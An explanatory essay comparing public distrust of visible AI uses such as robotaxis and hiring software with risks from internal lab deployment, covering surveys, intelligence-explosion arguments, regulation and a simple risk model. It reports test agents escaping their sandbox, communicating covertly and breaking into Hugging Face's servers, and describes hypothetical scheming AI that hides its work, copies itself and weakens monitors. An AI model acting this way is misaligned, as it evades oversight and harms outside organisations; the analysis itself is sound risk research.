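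### Memory and publicity

Visibility matters most in two theories about how people learn of risks. The first is the *availability heuristic*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973 as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, most people thought that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words are easier to recall by their first letter.

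A driverless car crash is easy to recall because it involves a street, a wrecked car and often a video. People who remember one will probably overestimate how often such crashes happen, since the millions of uneventful journeys leave no comparable memory. An AI agent's error inside a company usually leaves only a log file, so the availability heuristic predicts that outsiders will underestimate how often agents go wrong. One well-publicised case could change that quickly, as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 may have done.

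Availability works in one person's memory, while the *social amplification of risk* concerns what happens as news of an event spreads. Roger Kasperson and colleagues, who introduced the theory in 1988, argued that journalists, public agencies, campaign groups and friends all pass on signals about a risk and can strengthen or weaken them. A strong signal produces effects well beyond the original harm, such as lawsuits, lost sales and new regulation, and these can spread to other companies in the same industry.

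News of a robotaxi crash reaches many of these stations within hours. The police attend, the regulator asks for a report, local television shows the footage, and a drivers' union has a reason to keep publicizing the crash. When an AI agent makes an error, the first people to hear about it are the company's engineers and perhaps its lawyers, who may have good reasons to keep quiet. The news goes no further unless an employee talks or someone outside notices the damage. The theory therefore predicts a much larger public reaction to the crash, even if the agent did more harm. It also predicts a very large reaction to an agent's error that does become public, because every station would have a reason to repeat a story about AI escaping its makers' control.

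### How experts and the public rate the same risks

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. They converted the answers to a scale from −100, the lowest risk to the respondent personally, to +100, the highest. On average the public rated the risk higher, at 34.7, than the experts did, at 19.3.

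| Statement about AI in ten years | Experts' risk rating | Public's risk rating | Public minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps us have better relationships | −31.4 | 32.5 | 63.9 |
| Explains its decisions | −50.8 | 11.3 | 62.1 |
| Creates many jobs | −21.3 | 29.0 | 50.3 |
| Flies aeroplanes autonomously | −13.0 | 37.0 | 50.0 |
| Drives cars independently | −11.1 | 36.1 | 47.2 |
| Decides on medical treatments | 12.8 | 45.9 | 33.1 |
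| Can no longer be controlled by humans | 43.9 | 57.2 | 13.3 |
| Can optimise itself | 30.4 | 43.0 | 12.6 |
| Destroys humanity | 30.7 | 42.3 | 11.6 |
| Decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 56.3 | 58.0 | 1.7 |
| Can recreate itself | 60.0 | 51.8 | −8.2 |
| Is misused by criminals | 77.8 | 68.4 | −9.4 |

The first five rows show the survey's largest gaps between experts and the public. Three concern apparent benefits, which suggests that much of the public sees danger even in good news about AI. The other two concern planes and cars, where experts saw little risk and the public saw a good deal. The two groups almost agreed on hiring, so ignorance of the technology cannot explain public distrust of automated hiring.

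The statement closest to AI research automation is that AI can optimise itself. The public rated this as 7 points riskier than driverless cars, and rated AI beyond human control as riskier still, as Slovic's account predicts. The experts also rated self-optimising AI as riskier than driverless cars, but by about 41 points. The public was far more worried about cars than the experts were.

These ratings probably reflect how likely respondents thought each outcome was, as well as how bad it would be. Both groups rated AI that makes hiring decisions as riskier than AI that destroys humanity, presumably because many respondents marked down outcomes they thought unlikely. On a matching scale of likelihood, the experts rated the destruction of humanity at −76.0, or very improbable, while the public rated it at −19.8. Each person saw only 15 statements, so the average statement had only about 25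 expert ratings, and a few unusual answers could shift a gap by several points.

The experts were not specialists in catastrophic risk either. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 AI researchers, through their own academic networks and lists of authors and conference speakers, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 in the final sample, 77 came from Germany. The median expert had five years' experience in AI and five publications, and 62 described their knowledge as basic or well-informed, below the level the survey labelled "expert". Somebody who builds factory software could qualify as easily as somebody who studies how people might lose control of AI. The low ratings for driverless cars come from people who know roughly how such systems work, but the sample does not represent researchers who study runaway AI.

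## Where catastrophic risk arises

Researchers who specialise in catastrophic risk often think a model can be dangerous well before the public can use it. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, made an early version of this argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). METR contrasts AI models with ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even before it goes on sale. Outsiders might steal it, employees might misuse it, or the model might act on goals its developers never intended, possibly even during training. A safety test just before release would come too late to prevent any of these.

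Theft is the weakest reason to worry about unreleased models in particular. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says an unreleased model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. METR is concerned partly about reversibility. A company can withdraw a model or stop its staff from using it, but the model can still be stolen as long as the company keeps its *weights*, the learned settings that make it work.

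The other two dangers depend on what the model can reach and how closely anyone watches it. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models often have access to the company's code, training systems, safety tests and security controls. Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which obey harmful requests that the public version would refuse. Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that companies have weaker reasons to make internal versions safe and reliable, because their reputation with customers doesn't depend on those versions.

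In 2025, Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of what companies let their internal models do, so they reasoned from what the work requires. A model that helps build its successor has to run experiments on large amounts of computing power and change the company's code. If it writes code faster than engineers can read it, the company will be tempted to let it make changes without review. An agent could then take many further steps on live systems before anyone noticed an early mistake.

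Internal models are also usually ahead of public ones, though the gap varies. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026. The company announced it six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Delaney and colleagues think these periods of internal use have mostly become shorter since GPT-4, which was kept internal for six months, although companies rarely publish exact dates. They also think the periods could lengthen again, because a company may not want to sell its competitors a model that speeds up AI research.

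### Research that builds on itself

Automating AI research worries researchers because AI systems could develop better AI systems, which would then take over more of the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* If it ran fast enough, years of progress would take months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on better software because companies can use it almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

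Stix and colleagues assume that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, so a developer needs only a third of the computing power to reach the same performance a year later. They then suppose that an internal AI system raises the yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold. The company would then make a normal year's progress in six months, because tripling efficiency twice in a year gives a ninefold improvement.

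Whether further speed-ups follow after this one depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*. This is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on those computers. But each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before, so the workforce has to keep growing just to maintain the pace of doubling.

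If *r* is 1, the workforce doubles whenever the work does, and progress continues at the same rate. If *r* is 1.5, the workforce grows to about 2.8 times its size while the work doubles, so the next doubling takes about 70 per cent as long, and the one after that is shorter still. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling takes about 40 per cent longer, and progress gradually slows.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about 18 months if *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed it. They acknowledge that the data are limited and the model is simplified.

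Faster progress is dangerous if the things that keep AI safe don't speed up with it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) compares how much oversight AI research needs with how much it gets. Automation could speed up safety research as well, but institutions take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and AI may not make them much quicker. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that AI capabilities could outpace a company's own deliberations. As an example, Chan and colleagues say that AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

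Frequent upgrades would also leave less time for testing. Stix and colleagues expect a company to replace the AI system doing its research as soon as it has a better one. Outsiders might notice nothing, because software improvements don't require the new data centres that have so far signalled progress.

### Loss of control and concentration of power

Stix and colleagues develop two scenarios from these conditions. In the first, a company tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system does well, so the company gives it more computing power and less supervision. Reviews and legal checks slow it down, and it learns that quietly working around them gets results. Training rewards those results, which strengthens the habit. Eventually the system hides what it is doing, copies itself, weakens the tools that monitor it, and shapes its successors to share its aims. By the time staff discover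 this, they may be unable to stop the system.

Researchers call an AI system *misaligned* when its goals differ from those its developers intended, and say it is *scheming* when it pursues such goals covertly. According to Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026), this route to disaster requires a company to use a highly capable system for AI research, and that system to be both misaligned and inclined to scheme. Companies openly say they already use AI extensively in their research. Scheming is the doubtful condition. Stix and colleagues report that researchers have observed it only in clumsy forms, in controlled experiments. But a competent schemer would hide its intentions, so the lack of observed competent scheming is only weak reassurance.

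The second scenario could happen without any AI misbehaving. A company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model and use it to gain economic and political power, perhaps even to overthrow a government. An ordinary coup requires many people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan, but AI systems could do much of their work. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that the checks between companies, states and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think everyone else.

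Both scenarios are hypothetical, and they call for different remedies. Giving outsiders the same model would make it harder for a small group to dominate everyone else, but it would also give the model to people who want to cause harm. Wider access would do much less to protect against a scheming AI, because the company would still be using the system in its own research.

### Incidents in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of internal models causing trouble outside the company that made them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was testing its hacking ability with fewer safeguards than it applies to public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to communicate and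 get online, and some searched other companies' systems for the test's answers.

People inside OpenAI had already seen signs of this. Agents began leaving one another messages during training in May. Later that month, an internal team noticed some of them, as well as forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team fixed the immediate problems and testing resumed. The managers in charge did not know how significant the earlier messages were. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems over several days from about 11 July.

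On 16 July, Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation, and the company linked the intrusion to its agents the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from an OpenAI presentation that the company discovered its role when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, about ten days after the break-in began.

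The harm was modest. The agents gained control of some Hugging Face servers, obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The agents did not improve their scores. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate thought the agent was fairly cautiously exploring what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

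The case supports several steps in the argument about internal deployment. The model was unreleased, its safeguards were weaker than usual, and it acted on real systems for days before anyone stopped it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, so a customer would probably have had more trouble causing this incident than OpenAI's own researchers did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

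The incident is much weaker evidence for the loss-of-control scenario. The agents were taking a hacking test, so their skill at hacking was not accidental, and they had a short-term goal that investigators could identify. Some began to pursue access and information for the group rather than for their own tasks, which resembles the power-seeking that Stix and colleagues describe. But OpenAI stopped the tests and isolated the model once it understood what was happening. The incident did not involve a model secretly shaping its successor, and it provides no evidence on whether automated research compounds.

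Most of what the public knows also comes from the company responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside check, based on six days' work at OpenAI's premises by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the signals missed in May. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

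Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that Anthropic's leading systems have also launched cyberattacks from inside the test environments of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. That makes it harder to blame the July break-in on one company's carelessness alone.

### Misuse of released models

Someone who wants to start a pandemic or shut down a power grid probably doesn't work at an AI company, so they need a model they can buy, borrow or download. For this kind of danger, the release of a model matters more than anything that happens inside the company. METR agrees that tests before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, but argues that such tests are not enough.

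Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview follows the same reasoning. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the company thought general release would be irresponsible because the model could disable software that banks, power plants and armed forces rely on. He says some people doubted this, but JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft seemed to take it seriously. The US government has also focused on controlling access. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks.

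The danger could spread further as the technology becomes cheaper. Leicht expects that, unless somebody intervenes, open-source models on consumer hardware will eventually pose the risks that only the most advanced models pose today. A company can monitor people who use a model through its website and close their accounts, but it can do neither once they have downloaded the model to their own computers.

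Employees can misuse models too, with fewer obstacles if they have a helpful-only version. But a company knows who its employees are and can vet them, while a released model may reach millions of strangers. If misuse is the largest catastrophic risk, much of the danger comes from ordinary products, and the premise that catastrophic risk arises mainly in low-visibility uses looks doubtful. In that case, public distrust would also match the risk better than the argument assumes, because in YouGov's April survey, instructions for making weapons drew more opposition than diagnoses or legal advice.

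Even so, one person can use a chatbot that millions recognise as AI for a private conversation about pathogens, and neighbours who distrust chatbots won't notice. The public can see the product and object to things such as its release or the quality of its safeguards, but the company still decides both internally. With Mythos Preview, the internal stage worked as a safety measure because it gave Anthropic time to discover the hacking ability and limit who could use it.

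### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that danger builds up inside laboratories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and people's adoption of the products. A better model changes little until organisations rearrange their work around it, train their staff and satisfy regulators. Adoption tends to be especially slow where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

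Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A highly capable model can't shut down a power station it doesn't control. They expect businesses to keep AI under control because uncontrolled systems are unreliable and expensive. They also expect businesses to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so it would have to behave well for a long time before it could do catastrophic damage.

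They would put most defences against misuse where attacks arrive. A model that writes a persuasive email can't reliably distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but the recipient's email system can check the sender and block suspicious links. Similarly, a hospital can protect its computers whichever model an attacker uses.

If they are right, the danger lies in hospitals, power grids, armies and other institutions that might give AI too much control too quickly. Public distrust is one of the ordinary frictions that protect people there. A patient who insists on a human doctor would slow AI where it can do harm. Distrust of visible uses could therefore help prevent even a catastrophe, although a robotaxi company would still be an unlikely source of one.

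The Hugging Face incident is a difficult case for this view. The agents took access to another organisation's servers without waiting for it to adopt them or give them authority. OpenAI was developer, user and supervisor at once, so many of the outside frictions that slow a product's adoption were missing. Its commercial interest in keeping models under control did not stop it from running this one with reduced safeguards.

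Narayanan and Kapoor's position is consistent with some of this. The damage was limited, ordinary security alerts eventually worked, and OpenAI already had guardrails that would have caught the agents. Internal use is also a kind of deployment, and companies could subject it to the same frictions as any other. Their argument would be much harder to defend if an AI system gained lasting control over something important despite competent defences, and the Hugging Face incident did not come close to that.

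### Doubts that research will compound

Others accept that companies will automate much of their research but doubt that this will produce runaway progress. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names the AI researcher François Chollet among critics who expect diminishing returns or more basic limits to prevent the sudden arrival of systems beyond human control. In many sciences, researchers make the easy discoveries first, and each later advance takes more work. The estimates of *r* above 1 suggest that AI research can overcome this growing difficulty, but they come from a period when people did most of the research.

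Computing power is another possible limit. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a thousand AI researchers who share the same computers will spend much of their time waiting. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments reliably predict what will work at large scale, computing power limits progress much less. Nobody yet knows which is true. Training a new model can also take three months or more, so a company that has to wait for each one can't complete many rounds of improvement in a year.

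Any task that AI can't do would limit how much it can speed up research. If a tenth of the work still needs people, research can never become more than ten times faster, even if AI finishes the rest instantly. Chan and colleagues have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate, but they note that current systems cheat, disobey instructions and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

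If research doesn't compound, the most advanced internal models will probably stay weeks or months, rather than years, ahead of public ones. Governments and outside researchers would have more time to find problems, and a small group inside one company would find it harder to gain an overwhelming lead. Internal models would still pose some danger, because an agent with access to important systems can cause damage without an intelligence explosion. But a larger share of the risk would come from products that many people use.

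If research does compound, the risk shifts towards a few companies' internal systems. However cautiously hospitals and transport authorities adopted AI, they would have little effect on a model that was improving itself elsewhere. The dangers of misuse would also arrive sooner, since the same process could quickly produce a model able to design biological weapons. That model might harm the public only after release or theft, but the company would have created the capability in private.

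The premise that catastrophic risk arises mainly in low-visibility uses is therefore strongest for loss of control and concentration of power, and weakest for biological and cyber attacks by customers. The Hugging Face incident shows that internal agents can escape supervision and harm outsiders, but it doesn't show which danger is largest. Better evidence on compounding would help settle that question. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, because nobody can estimate *r* properly without those figures.

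## How distrust turns into delay, with a worked example

Distrust slows a particular use of AI only if somebody can act on that distrust. Distrust causes delay in five main ways: customers refuse a product, workers resist it, courts award damages, legislators block it, and investors or insurers hold back money. A robotaxi company can lose passengers, lawsuits and permits because people distrust its cars, but a laboratory that runs an unreleased model for its own research has no passengers or permits to lose.

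### Customers and workers

Customers can refuse a product only if they recognise it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how worldwide consumption of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese fell by more than 25 per cent after Switzerland recalled 200 tons of it for bacterial contamination. French producers suffered along with the Swiss. Shoppers knew which cheese to avoid and could buy another. Someone who dislikes robotaxis can likewise call a cab with a driver. A job applicant has much less power, because she may not know that screening software is being used, and refusing it may mean giving up the job. The software company's customer is the employer. When an AI company uses its own model in-house, nobody outside the company has a purchase to refuse.

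Workers can resist uses of AI that customers never see. Therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare provider, have made limits on AI part of their contract negotiations, in a dispute that has included picket lines and hunger strikes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser workers launch war against AI* (2026). City staff in Oakland, California, voted by 94.1 per cent in October 2026 to authorise a strike. newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία* reports that they then won a three-year agreement under which the city must retrain or reassign people whose jobs are at risk from automation instead of dismissing them. The city can still use AI, but it has less reason to automate because it can't save on salaries by dismissing those workers.

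Even workers need someone to tell them what their employer is doing. Unions at Yale University say the university introduced Clarity AI, a tool for administrative and library work, without the 90 days' notice their agreement requires. Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026) reports that Yale had invested $150 million in the tool. Staff who learn about a tool only once it is running can no longer delay its introduction. Hollywood writers have bargained for information as well as limits. Mondaq's *AI Stays At Center Stage At Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* describes a 2026 agreement that requires regular meetings about studios' use of AI, and written notice when a studio licenses scripts for training certain public AI systems.

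Most workers have no such terms, even in unionised workplaces. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has negotiated 283 contracts at American news organisations, and only 57 of them mention AI, according to WTOP News' *Growing more complex by the day* (2026). Managers are often reluctant to commit themselves. At ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, the union agreed with the principles of the company's AI policy but wanted them in the contract. Scott reports in *ProPublica journalists go on strike partly over use of AI* that the company said it was too soon to know how AI would affect its work.

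### Courts and legislators

In August 2025 a federal jury awarded $243 million against Tesla over a 2019 crash that killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and the driver was reportedly looking for a phone he had dropped. The jurors held Tesla 33 per cent responsible, and $200 million of the award was punitive. The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict, the first by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot accident. Tesla has since settled at least four more Autopilot suits, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes another settlement over a death in 2023.

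Damages make a product more expensive without forbidding it, and a company that can afford to settle may continue much as before. As with Waymo's freeway ban, only the part of the award that came from distrust counts as friction. Above all, a victim has to know whom to sue. The family in the Tesla case knew which car had hit their daughter, but when Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, even OpenAI didn't yet know who was responsible.

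Legislators have slowed robotaxis mainly by leaving the law as it is. New York requires a licensed driver to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel, so a driverless taxi service can't start until the law changes. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow such services outside New York City. Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026) reports that groups representing taxi and rideshare drivers had opposed it as a threat to jobs and safety. Hochul withdrew the proposal even though opposition was nowhere near a "fever pitch", according to Streetsblog's *Gov. Hochul Just Says 'Way-No' to Driverless Cabs* (2026). One opponent in the state Assembly said she and her colleagues had not yet met to discuss the plan.

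Something similar happened in Massachusetts. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Boston Globe report that the governor's office dropped language legalising driverless taxis from an economic development bill after meeting labour leaders, including those of a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that a driverless-car bill in Illinois had stalled by November 2026 while rideshare drivers warned of job losses.

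Where the law forbids driverless taxis until legislators permit them, inaction keeps them off the road, but it leaves internal deployment of AI legal. A new law might not stop internal deployment either. Kwon and Casper examine a federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would prohibit companies from deploying models that break its rules. But the bill defines deployment as releasing a model, or giving access to it, outside the developer's custody. Officials could demand a company's code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

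### Insurers and investors

Insurers and investors have a reason to care about everything a company does, even in private, because any of it could cost them money. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers that specialise in AI think the biggest developers are accumulating potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, partly from incidents such as hacking by rogue agents. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models that pays at most $50 million. Insurers often test a system in simulations before they cover it, which amounts to an outside audit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public have drawn more attention to these gaps in cover.

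Companies that buy AI face a similar problem. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes standard forms, effective from January 2026, that insurers can add to ordinary business liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. A business that cannot insure against an AI agent's mistakes may hesitate to let the agent deal with customers.

Much of this caution comes from the difficulty of predicting losses, and would exist even if the public liked AI. It also hasn't stopped the largest developers. One insurance executive says these companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells that much, and they can pay many claims out of their own funds.

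Customers therefore have almost no way to refuse internal deployment, and courts and legislators can do little about a use they don't know about. Employees can see it directly, but they may not share the public's distrust, and speaking out may end their careers. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but New York's similar RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, according to Kwon and Casper.

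### A simple model

The following model is the author's illustration, and all its values are invented. It shows how distrust could slow AI considerably on average while barely reducing catastrophic risk.

Suppose there are *n* uses of AI. Use *i* carries a share *r*ᵢ of all catastrophic risk from AI, and the shares add up to 1. (These shares have nothing to do with the *r* that measures returns to research effort.) The use meets friction *f*ᵢ, written as a fraction, so 0.40 means a 40 per cent cut in activity. If the risk from each use falls in proportion to its activity, the share of total risk removed is

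*R* = *f*₁*r*₁ + *f*₂*r*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*r*ₙ

| Use | Friction (*f*) | Share of risk (*r*) | Risk removed (*f* × *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.0080 |
| Hiring software | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.0030 |
| Enterprise agents | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0185 |
| Internal research use | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All four | 0.1875 (average) | 1.00 (total) | 0.0295 (total) |

Average friction is about 19 per cent, but risk falls by only about 3 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of that reduction comes from enterprise agents, although they face little friction. Even with a complete ban on driverless cars and hiring software, risk would fall by less than 5 per cent in total.

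The gap between average friction and risk removed depends on whether friction is high where risk is high. Statisticians measure this with the covariance. For each use, subtract the average friction from its friction, subtract the average share of risk from its share, and multiply the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products, and it gives

*R* = average friction + *n* × covariance of *f* and *r*

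In the example the covariance is −0.0395. Four times that is −0.158, and 0.1875 − 0.158 = 0.0295, the same answer as before. If friction were unrelated to how risky a use is, the covariance would be zero and risk would fall by 19 per cent. The claim that distrust slows the wrong things means that the covariance is strongly negative.

Economists use the same identity to study productivity. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) starts from a method that splits an industry's productivity into the unweighted average of firms' productivity and a covariance term, which is larger when the more productive firms have larger market shares. The covariance in that paper is a sum instead of an average, so it doesn't need the factor *n*.

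### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose first that something, such as a shortage of computing power, cuts the remaining activity in every use by a tenth. The remaining risk then falls from 97.05 per cent to 87.3 per cent of its original level, so the total reduction rises from about 3 per cent to about 13 per cent. Whether public opposition can cause such a slowdown, for example by blocking data centres, is a separate question.

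If we now remove the shortage and raise friction to 0.15 on enterprise agents and 0.10 on internal research, risk again falls by about 13 per cent, this time without slowing driverless cars or hiring software any further. Legislators might bring this about if distrust of everyday AI led voters to support rules for frontier models.

Distrust could also push activity out of sight. Return to the original values, and suppose that a fraction *d* of the suppressed activity reappears in a hidden channel, where each unit of activity is *m* times as risky as before. The hidden activity puts back *dm* times the risk that friction removed, so the net reduction is

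*R* × (1 − *dm*)

If a quarter of the activity reappears and is twice as risky, *dm* is 0.5 and the reduction halves to about 1.5 per cent. If half reappears and is three times as risky, *dm* is 1.5 and total risk rises by about 1.5 per cent. Friction does more harm than good whenever *dm* exceeds 1. If only a tenth reappears, the hidden activity would have to be more than ten times as risky for that to happen.

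### Where the model could mislead

Risk may not rise and fall in proportion to activity. If a single escaped agent could cause a catastrophe, cutting a company's agents from 1,000 to 900 might barely reduce the danger. But a modest cut in computing power could remove a lot of risk if it kept AI research just below the speed at which progress starts to compound. Friction can even make the remaining activity more dangerous. Kasperson and colleagues report that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of operation.

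If distrust delays an enterprise agent for two years and the company then releases it unchanged, most of the risk is only postponed. The delay permanently reduces risk only if somebody uses the time to make the agent safer or to prepare defences. Both outcomes count as the same friction in the model.

The average of 19 per cent depends on how one divides AI into uses. Splitting internal research into coding and experiments, both with zero friction, would lower the average to 15 per cent without changing the risk removed. The average also gives each use equal weight, however much activity it involves.

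The example's largest weakness is that nobody has measured *r*ᵢ. Giving 60 per cent of the risk to internal research assumes much of the conclusion of the argument about laboratories. The example also leaves out public chatbots, and this omission could matter a great deal if the main danger is a customer who wants to make a biological weapon. Suppose chatbots carry half of all catastrophic risk and meet friction of 0.10, while the other four uses keep their friction and divide the remaining risk in the same proportions as before. Risk then falls by about 6.5 per cent, more than twice the original reduction, although average friction is slightly lower at 17 per cent.

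## Driverless cars and software agents under the rules

A driverless taxi in California needs permits before it carries anyone, and the state's DMV can restrict it immediately if it poses a hazard. A software agent that pays a company's invoices or rewrites its code needs no general permit, and no American agency is responsible for monitoring it. Public fear of driverless cars probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because roads were regulated long before these cars existed, and much of that law would apply to them even if everybody liked them.

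### Permits and test miles

California rewrote its rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before applying to deploy them commercially. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks, which the state had previously excluded from the programme.

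Before a company tests its vehicles on public roads, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires it to test them under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it plans to use. The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, and it can't charge passengers during testing.

To deploy the vehicles, the company submits a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that they are safe. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to cover cybersecurity, daily operations and the AI itself, and lets the department consult outside experts. The company must also tell local authorities which roads the vehicles will use and when. To add a new area, a new type of road or longer hours later, it must apply again, usually after another 25,000 test miles.

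Federal checks before launch are lighter, because carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can examine the certification afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla launched a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's paperwork the same day, with the cars already in service (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

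A company whose vehicle doesn't meet the standards can request an exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received the first commercial exemption for robotaxis in July 2026. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), the exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes and mirrors, and lets NHTSA adjust what Zoox may do as its technology matures. Zoox still needs state permits.

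### Reports, recalls and restrictions

Once driverless cars are in service, California requires companies to report quarterly on miles driven, system failures and each time a car gets stuck in traffic and needs rescuing. Staff must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Since July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice, which the company must forward to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

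The DMV can also demand information from a company after a credible report from the public or on a publicly accessible platform, and can suspend the company if it fails to answer. A pedestrian's video can therefore start a legal inquiry. Few other parts of the rules let public complaints lead directly to enforcement.

Since 2021, the federal regulator NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes in which automated driving software was running during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash involving a driverless car within five days if anyone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies report less serious crashes monthly if they cause more than $1,000 of damage, and in some cases if they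 cause less. A company that files late or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

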